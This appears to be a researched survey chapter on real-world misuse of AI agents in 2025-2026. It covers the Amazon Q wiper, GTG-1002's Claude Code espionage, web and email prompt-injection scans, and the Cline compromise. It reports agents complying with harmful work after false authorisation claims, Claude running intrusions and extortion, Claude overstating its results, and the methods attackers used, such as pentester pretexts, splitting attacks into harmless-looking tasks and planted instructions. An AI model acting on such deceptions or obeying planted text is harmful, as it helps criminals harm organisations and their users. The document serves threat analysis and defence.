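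The code instructed the agent to destroy data rather than steal it, by erasing the user's files and deleting whatever the user had in the cloud. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, reports that the hacker claimed to have got in just by submitting a proposed change. As with Nx, the weak point was an automated job with too much authority. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the system that built the extension held a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. The hacker used that token to add the code, and Amazon's release process included it automatically.

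Amazon had therefore sent its customers code that contained instructions for an agent to destroy their data. AWS says that no harm followed because the code had a syntax error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability listing, specifies that the code did run when a user opened the extension, but the error stopped it from successfully calling the agent. The model never received the instructions, so its safety training played no part in the outcome.

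The hacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning, and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". A deliberate fault would look the same as an accidental one, so the code doesn't show which it was. 404 Media judged the risk of wiping to be low, but the hacker said the same access would have allowed much worse, and AWS's description of the token gives no reason to doubt that.

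AWS cancelled and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to delete any copies because they still contained the inactive code. Its first public statement was less frank. SC Media quotes AWS as saying on 23 July that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification", but the bulletin updated two days later confirms that customers received the code. The evidence that nobody lost data comes mainly from AWS's own inspection, but outsiders could check the error because it is in code that AWS had already distributed.

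Criminals have continued to use programmers' AI tools to get into their computers. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a case from as recently as November. The Nx figures give some idea of what a working version of the Amazon extension might have done. Many agents would probably have refused, stalled or looked only in one folder, as they did in the Nx attack six weeks later. A failure rate of three in four reduces what a thief can collect, but a wiper with that rate still destroys the data of one in four users it reaches.

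## Attackers who deceived the agents they operated

The Nx malware started agents that its victims had already installed. An attacker can also open an account and run his own agent. He can then instruct it directly instead of hiding text in an email or a web page. But the model is trained to refuse harmful work, so he gets around this by making the work look legitimate.

Attackers can easily pose as penetration testers, because companies hire testers to attack their networks. A tester scans a client's network, looks for weaknesses and tries out passwords, often with the same free tools that criminals use, but with the client's consent. The model receives the tester's commands but cannot verify that consent. If it refused all such work, it would be useless to people who defend networks, but if it accepts any user's claim of consent, attackers can get its help by lying. In the best-documented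 cases of 2025, the operators claimed to have permission.

### Symantec's test of Operator

In January 2025 OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. In March the security company Symantec tested whether Operator could carry out an attack from start to finish with little human help, and described the test in *AI: Advent of Agents Opens New Possibilities for Attackers*. The researchers asked the agent to find out who held a certain job at their organisation, work out that person's email address, write a script that would collect information about the person's computer, and send the person the script by email with a convincing reason to run it. The target was Dick O'Brien, a member of their team.

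Operator refused at first, objecting that the job involved unsolicited email and potentially sensitive information. The researchers then added a statement that the target had authorised them to email him, and Operator started work without asking for proof.

Operator found O'Brien's name quickly, since his name and job title appear often on Symantec's website and in the press. His email address was not public, so Operator inferred it from the addresses of other people at Broadcom, Symantec's parent company. It read several web pages about the scripting language before writing the script. It wrote an email urging O'Brien to run the script and sent it from a Google account that the researchers had named "IT Support". The story also involved an invented person, Eric Hogan, and Operator sent the email without confirming that he existed.

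This was a single staged test against a colleague. Symantec doesn't report how often the same request would succeed, or that O'Brien ran the script, which would only have gathered information. The test therefore covers reconnaissance and the delivery of a fraudulent email, but not a break-in. The researchers chose the steps themselves, and a person could have completed them without much trouble. Symantec called the tasks "relatively straightforward" compared with what a skilled attacker can do. The refusal is more informative, because Operator recognised the problem with the request and then dropped its objection in response to a claim that took the researchers no effort to make.

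### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Within months, a criminal used a similar claim in attacks on real victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes an operator it calls GTG-2002, who used the coding agent Claude Code to break into organisations and blackmail them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Hacker News dates the thefts to July, but Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June.

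Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions that applies to every session. The operator claimed in this file that he was testing network security under official support contracts. The file also described his preferred methods and how to rank targets, so he did not have to repeat the false claim or the instructions for each new task.

Claude scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to connect to their companies remotely, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. During live break-ins it located important servers and extracted passwords. It also disguised hacking tools so that security software would not recognise them. Afterwards it searched the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own figures. The operator threatened to publish the data, rather than encrypting it and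 selling back the key as most ransom gangs do. The Japan Times (2025) reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, while Anthropic writes in its key findings that some exceeded $500,000.

The stolen data included medical records, bank details and documents from a defence contractor, but Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 17 organisations lost data or whether any of them paid. The ransom notes and summaries in its report are simulations, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the originals. In August Anthropic wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but in November, when contrasting the operation with a campaign it considered much more autonomous, it wrote that people had been very much in the loop and directing the operation. These statements can both be true if the operator set the goals and Claude chose how to reach them.

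Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier to recognise this kind of activity.

### How GTG-1002 used Claude

GTG-1002 ran that campaign. Anthropic judges with high confidence that the group is sponsored by the Chinese state. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

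Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the dangers of its models, added details under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

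GTG-1002 needed far more preparation than Symantec's researchers did. It built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that divided an attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code. The framework tracked progress and used the results of one task to set the next. It also connected Claude to freely available tools for scanning networks, attacking databases and cracking passwords. The group ran many accounts and hid their origin behind a network of relays.

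The operators deceived Claude in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025), they also told Claude that it worked for such a firm. Their framework also kept each instance of Claude from seeing the whole attack. A request to check whether a password works, or to sort the contents of a database, looks like routine technical work if nothing else in the prompt suggests a crime. Splitting the attack into such requests hid most of the evidence that the operators' claim was false. They also spread the tasks over many accounts, so anyone who reviewed one account would find only fragments. The deception lasted long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

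### From reconnaissance to stolen credentials

Each attack began when a person specified a target. Before the attacker had any access, Claude carried out reconnaissance on several targets at once, keeping the work on each separate. It catalogued the systems reachable from outside, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses.

Claude next tested the weaknesses it had found and wrote code to exploit them. In one example from Anthropic, Claude's part of a break-in took one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude used the code to enter the target's network only after that approval. In one of the successful intrusions, it then mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems.

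With further approval, Claude collected credentials from inside the network and tried them on one system after another to work out which services each one opened and how much access it gave. The attackers reviewed the results and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems. At one technology company, Claude then searched databases, extracted account details, created an extra account for later use, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of such a theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person, who approved what to take, worked for five to twenty minutes.

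Claude also documented everything as it went, so one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams after the first phase of spying.

People made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. The main ones were whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use the stolen credentials, and which data to keep.

Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

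### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The most quoted figure from the case is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic has defined the work in several ways. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work, with people contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the shorter post, it refers to the whole campaign. Graham was clearer in his written testimony, where he said that Claude automated about 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks and that people did the rest, reviewing its output and directing it.

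A share of tasks is different from a share of time or difficulty. In Anthropic's two timed examples, humans did only about 3 to 5 percent of the work by time, if the shortest times are paired with each other and the longest with each other. But those few minutes included the decisions that the rest of the work depended on.

Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote thousands per second in its shorter post and corrected this the next day.) No person could have typed them at that rate, so the speed is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself, because the framework, which was ordinary software written by people, also issued requests and managed the move from one phase to the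 next.

The estimate leaves out the work of building that framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic could also observe only what happened through Claude, so its records would show little of the time operators spent elsewhere, maintaining servers or checking whether a password worked. The figure doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools, either. When Claude starts a network scanner, the scanner does the scanning, and a simple script could have started it too. Finally, a task counts as automated even if it achieved nothing, which matters because most of the campaign's intrusions failed.

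Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. He did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it, but it conveys the practical effect better than the percentage does. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic", but Anthropic's shorter post called it the first large-scale cyberattack executed "without substantial human intervention". That claim is hard to reconcile with a custom-built framework and repeated approvals. The phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", from the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), fits the evidence better.

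### Doubts about the report, and the replies

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has accessed their systems. A specialist writing as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, made a similar complaint and added that little in the report could be verified. Anthropic did not name the tools the group had used.

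Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Private sharing can protect those partners, but nobody else can use it to check Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has since added the case as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Its entries for individual techniques all cite Anthropic's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

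The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity. Volexity also described a group with suspected links to China, published indicators, and inferred from the group's pace and some nonsensical decisions that it was using language models. This shows that a company can publish such details. But Anthropic did not have to infer the use of AI, because it had records of the attackers' use of Claude.

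Indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because an address may show that an intruder was present but not how much of the work a model did. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for its disclosure but asked for evidence of which tasks AI had truly accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the output had been. Graham answered only part of this in testimony a month later. Publishing everything she listed, including prompts and code, would also have helped imitators, but Anthropic could have given counts of failures and interventions without that risk.

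The two sides disagreed less about novelty than the tone of the dispute suggested. Beaumont wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them, and Graham agreed that none were fundamentally new. Anthropic's claim was about speed and scale. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that claim but asked whether the advantage was big enough to make attackers choose a language model, despite its limitations, over other kinds of automation.

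Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time". But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it complied, and Anthropic has not published how often Claude refused. Other results also make the compliance less surprising. Operator complied after one claim was added to the request, and Claude refused only about a quarter of the time when the Nx malware asked it to look for secrets.

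Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security professional, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral judge, since Meta competed with Anthropic and released such models. Anthropic did use the case politically when Graham cited it in Congress to support government testing of AI models and limits on selling advanced chips to China. But Anthropic also told customers in the report that spies had used its product for weeks and that the product had made things up, which companies don't usually admit in advertising.

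The choice of Claude puzzled several people. Saade thought a Chinese state group would do better to build something privately than to use an American service whose owner watches for abuse, and she suggested that the group had wanted to be noticed. Graham thought the group chose Claude because American models were the best available. The attribution rested on the group's technical infrastructure, its choice of targets and its habits, such as keeping Chinese working hours, pausing for lunch and observing national holidays. Habits alone are weak evidence, because another group could share or imitate them, and Klein said he could not disclose everything. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, as *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports. The account of how Claude took part does not depend on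 who ran the group.

Anthropic's records are strong evidence that someone used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The estimate of how autonomously Claude Code acted comes from the company's own reading of those records, and outsiders still can't check it.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

One well-documented campaign can't show what most attackers do with an agent. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify using MITRE's catalogue, so the sample isn't random even among banned accounts, and it excludes anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

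Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, with about 67% using it to develop malware. Although 80% misused Claude Code, an agent, only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one system to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also measures how concerning an account is, not how much damage it did, and because the parts are added together, an account can score fairly high without any known victim. What people used Claude for changed less. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became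 8.9% more frequent, developing malware and other attack tools became 12% less frequent, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. These figures are consistent with a gradual shift from preparing attacks to breaking into systems.

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in score to how the group combined the techniques and let the agent carry them out. However, they treat each account as one actor, and GTG-1002 used many accounts. If other groups did the same, the study may count some of them several times.

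### How far the method had spread by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic claims that GTG-1002's way of working has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", including state spies, criminals and political activists. Five of the cases illustrate this range.

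| Group | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Targets | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage operators, consistent with the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters | Many companies, including software suppliers | More than a terabyte from one technology provider |
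| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Travel and finance companies, then about 30 AI companies in four days | About 26 gigabytes from one victim and an AI vendor's access keys |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations linked to European politics | Internal access to at least 14 of them |

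In November 2025, building the framework took a well-resourced group, and Klein considered this the hardest part. By 2026 attackers could download similar frameworks, and both GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 did so. The human effort behind GTG-1002 is therefore less reassuring than critics had found it, because one group's work can save the next group most of the effort.

The word "every" covers only the classes of attacker that Anthropic investigated, and the company describes the published cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. Spies, criminals and activists have all tried operations run largely by agents, but such operations can still be uncommon. The claim is therefore compatible with the low share of banned accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network.

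The agents' autonomy also varied. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents collecting documents from websites on a schedule, without supervision. One ShinyHunters affiliate used agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. GTG-20006's agents automatically altered its malware whenever security software recognised it, until the software no longer did, but its operators still chose individual targets. Across the cases, people still selected victims, reviewed results and decided how to make money. Anthropic also cautions that autonomy does not determine harm, since a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

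Several of these operators also ran their agents through other people's accounts. GTG-50029, an activist, used stolen keys to AI services for a month, which let the activist's requests blend in with those of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during break-ins and used them to run further attacks, so earlier victims paid for the attacks on later ones. An investigator who traced the requests would at first find an innocent customer. GTG-50020, a criminal seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, planted hidden instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that caused it to expose its keys, but never gained access to the model.

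Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so their results don't show what they could do with the strongest models.

Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who repeated an old complaint, dismissing the new report as "more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is less true than it was in November 2025, because Anthropic has now published network addresses, domains or other indicators that defenders can look for, though only for several of the groups. Microsoft had also reported in July 2026 on the method GTG-20006 used to reach travellers through hotel wifi. Such evidence can confirm that an attack took place and how the intruder got in, but the finding on how much of the work Claude did is still Anthropic's own.

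## How real attacks compare with demonstrations

Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 and its successors in detail because the attackers ran their agents on its service. Attacks that plant text for someone else's agent to read are harder to count, since the text could be anywhere and the attacker doesn't need an account with the model's developer. Researchers have published dozens of demonstrations of such attacks. Investigators have traced very few real ones, and in some of those the role of the planted text is still uncertain.

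### A catalogue of 36 cases

The catalogue by Brodt and colleagues covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call the cases prominent or popular, and their analysis gives no other rule for choosing them. They count how many of seven stages each case went through. In the first stage, hostile text enters the model's prompt, and the last is an action such as theft. In between, the attack may jailbreak the model, carry out reconnaissance, persist into later sessions, let the attacker send new orders, or spread to other agents and programs. No case went through more than five stages.

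The last column of this table is a count from their list of cases, not a figure they give.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Attacks on unwilling victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

The cases with four or more stages add up to 22, while the abstract gives the total as at least 21. The difference is probably an attack from 2024, because the text lists two five-stage attacks for that year and the summary table lists three. The introduction's figure of 15 matches the count for the last period alone.

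Brodt and colleagues report a real loss of money in only one case, the Freysa wallet contest. The other 35 cases are studies and tests, and many of these, including EchoLeak, involved products with real customers.

The evidence for growth in stages is also weaker than it looks. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but two more such cases in 2024 would have made that year's share the higher one. The counts also depend on how persistence is scored. Brodt and colleagues count a message as persistent if it waits in a mailbox or shared folder until a search retrieves it, which is how EchoLeak, an attack that needed one email, gets four stages. If they didn't count this as persistence, five of the 22 cases would drop to three stages.

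Choosing prominent cases probably adds to the trend. Thieves have no reason to add stages that a theft doesn't need, but researchers get attention for showing something new, so prominent demonstrations tend to become more elaborate whatever criminals are doing.

### Planted text on public websites

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Early attempts had mostly turned up articles about prompt injection that quoted examples.

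Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or asked them to add useful context to summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep agents off the site, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some pages told the AI to collect credentials and email them to an address the attacker chose. Other pages told agents to delete the user's files, though Google thought this was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

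Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

The low sophistication may partly reflect the search method. Well-known phrases are the easiest to search for, and pranksters and beginners are the most likely to use them. Google acknowledges that it might have missed less common wording.

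Unit 42 drew a more alarming conclusion in March 2026 from its own monitoring of the web, writing that attackers were "actively" weaponising planted text. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6% of cases). Others included destroying data (14.2%) and getting harmful content past an AI moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 had little information about which attempts worked, so it rated their severity by the attacker's apparent intent. It therefore rated a hidden instruction on one website to delete the AI's database as critical, although an assistant that only summarises pages could not carry it out.

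Its most developed case is a scam page selling "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Someone had clearly put work into this and stood to make money from it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad reviewer in actual use.

The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week as Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page written to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal and another written to make them reveal a secret key. The request for the key also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have come from a training exercise. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds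 a page that steered agents towards a donation link. Unit 42 had listed a $5,000 PayPal request and a hidden donation link the month before. Forcepoint and Unit 42 probably looked at some of the same pages, so adding their findings together would count those pages twice.

According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, though people also copy such text from one another. In July the security company Zscaler reported further attempts, on sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

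### What the scans cannot show

A web scan can show that planted text exists, but not that any agent has read or obeyed it. The $5,000 request can succeed only if someone sends an agent to that page and the agent can make payments. An investigator would need the agent's records or the victim's bank statement to confirm a theft.

The scans also miss most of the channels researchers used in their demonstrations. EchoLeak arrived by email, the Slack AI attack in a chat message, and the attacks on Now Assist and Cursor in tickets. None of these would be in a public archive. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google says people have found prompt injections there too, and it has left them for a separate study. Finding few serious attacks on public web pages is therefore weak evidence about attacks through private channels.

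Email security companies can see some of that private traffic. Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, one such company, wrote in May 2026 that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept. The hidden text they saw most often was meant to get a fraudulent message past an AI security filter. One sender had copied the small print of a genuine Adidas newsletter into a fake storage warning, and another had used a passage from a romance novel. Neither passage gave the model an instruction, so both are more like the innocent words spammers have long used to pad their messages than like EchoLeak. Bertiger and Wescott put headline-making injections at under 1%, but did not say what that was a percentage of.

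Some emails do contain instructions for AI models. A fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025 included hidden text telling any language model to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool security tools still made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in June. Text that looks like an injection can also have another purpose. The phishing campaign Microsoft reported in September used invisible characters to break up words such as "funding" so that ordinary filters would not recognise them.

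By October at least one fraudster was writing for agents as well as people. On 26 October, Sublime Security published a notice about an invoice fraud campaign that included a prompt injection aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the messages demanded about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers. The injected instructions were hidden from human readers, but an agent would have received them along with the invoice. The campaign resembled the invoice example that Surapani and colleagues had used to explain the confused deputy. Adding the hidden text carried little risk for the sender, because the invoice could still deceive a person if an agent ignored the instructions.

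Criminals may soon be able to buy such text ready-made. In 2026, the email security company Proofpoint found tools for indirect prompt injection on sale in underground forums and described them as still experimental. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they are not evidence that the tools work.

### The Cline compromise

Demonstrations continued through 2026. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke agents in different ways within ten days in July. But 2026 also brought incidents, beginning with Cline, in which attackers seem to have gained access through planted text.

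Cline is a coding agent that its makers develop in public on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job in which Claude read every new issue (a bug report or request that any GitHub user can submit) and could run commands while handling it. The job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published nightly versions and held the tokens needed to publish them. An outsider who got Claude to run a command could tamper with the stored files and wait for the publishing job to use them.

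The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times without a useful answer, as he recounts in *Clinejection* (2026), and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within half an hour. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced every token.

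Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an unauthorised party used the exposed token on 17 February to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline withdrew the version about eight hours later.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counted about 4,000 downloads. That number is plausible, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. But automated systems also download packages, and one person may download the same package several times, so the attack probably affected fewer than 4,000 people. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says that nobody accessed user data.

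The people closest to the case did not confirm that the attacker got the token through a prompt injection, although LWN's summary states this without qualification. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the triage job and treats the incident as an example of the danger, but never states outright that this attacker did so. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February. He called the triage job the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

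The best evidence comes from Michael Bargury, the researcher behind the Copilot demonstrations of 2024. He searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from the evening of 27 January, US Eastern time (Bargury, 2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*). Its title contained a prompt injection based on one that Khan had tested on a public copy of Cline's repository. The issue's author closed it about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". Bargury could not recover the program the injection was meant to fetch, and neither he nor Cline has published a record of Claude obeying the injection. Injection is therefore very probably the cause, but this is unconfirmed. The triage job's log from that evening could settle the question.

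Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had just tested a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for that purpose. The addition to Cline was harmless, which also suggests a bug hunter. But Cline had not agreed to an intrusion, nor had its users agreed to receive OpenClaw, so this was an incident even if the intruder meant it as a demonstration.

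### Keys stolen from AI companies

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains firmer evidence of injection by criminals. In the clearest case, GTG-50020 used planted instructions to get keys from an AI vendor's automated testing sandbox. According to Anthropic, the keys gave access to several AI providers' services, and the criminal used them to keep attacking the vendor and others. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the criminal's later attacks on about thirty AI companies succeeded.

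The report also describes several attackers who used prompt injection to extract keys to AI services from companies that use LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from different suppliers. Anthropic does not give the number of victims or the amount lost. The report mentions OpenClaw only once in this connection, in a list of methods that opportunistic criminals use. That is evidence that criminals target OpenClaw, but it does not document a particular break-in.

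Anthropic could follow these attackers from the planted text to the stolen key because they were using Claude. No web scan could do that. Anthropic might never have learned of a similar attack run with another company's model.

In the Cline and sandbox cases, the target was an automated system that processed outsiders' text and had a credential within reach. Neither attack needed an employee to ask a question at the right moment, as the Slack AI demonstration did. The attackers also needed less from the model than in EchoLeak, where Copilot had to find the data and send it out. GTG-50020 needed only the keys from the sandbox and could then continue with conventional methods, and the Cline intruder seems to have needed Claude only to run one command.

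### Alibaba's questions to agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes the most recent case. In early December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that some of his queries returned a long text addressed to his AI agent. The text included a request for the computer's login name and public network address, the address of the project's code, and details of the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. Zenity and Unit 42 had asked for much the same information about agents in their reconnaissance tests.

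Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer, however, got the same text in reply to a single request. He supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The purpose was defensive if Alibaba's account is right, but the method was still indirect prompt injection, sent to a customer's agent through an official service. A scan of public websites could not have found it, and another forum user tried and failed to reproduce it.

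### Why known attacks are so few

The best-supported explanation is that criminals have easier ways to get what they want. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as chief executives and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The sender may have used AI to write the template, but the scam did not require an agent to follow instructions. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Anthropic lists prompt injection among such criminals' methods, but most of the affiliates' intrusions began with compromised credentials. The affiliates ran capable agents themselves, so they probably did not choose this route out of ignorance of the technology.

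This explanation also fits the exceptions. Injection is easy when a company lets an agent act on text from anyone and leaves a valuable key within its reach. Cline had done both, so anyone with a GitHub account could attempt it.

A second reason, according to Google, is that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. In the Nx attack, for example, the coding agents on victims' machines mostly refused, stalled or searched the wrong folder. But Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted text in every test that Khan ran on his copy of Cline's job, even though it had been the hardest model to attack in Gray Swan's competition, where only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. These results are compatible because the competition averaged good and bad attacks in many situations, while Khan was repeating an attack on one badly protected job. An attacker who can rehearse on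 a copy of the target therefore faces much less uncertainty than one would expect from the average success rate.

Unreliability also deters some attackers more than others. A spy with one chance at a ministry would hesitate to depend on a model that behaves unpredictably, but a fraudster who sends thousands of invoices already expects most of them to fail and loses little by adding a line for AI agents. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. In ForcedLeak, a demonstration catalogued by Brodt and colleagues, the researchers got data out of Salesforce's agent through an expired web address that anyone could buy for $5.

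There may also have been too few agents worth attacking. Bertiger and Wescott expect few injection attacks on mailbox agents until those agents become common, and Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable. If they are right, the small number of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. The October invoice campaign came five months after Bertiger and Wescott wrote and is consistent with their prediction, but one campaign can't establish a trend.

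Some attacks have surely gone unrecognised. The Cline intruder renamed the issue within minutes and later disappeared from GitHub. Bargury could reconstruct the attempt only because an independent archive had kept a copy. No such archive exists for a company's mailboxes or internal tickets. When an agent leaks a password, the victim may learn only that somebody logged in with it. Companies may also prefer not to publish what they find.

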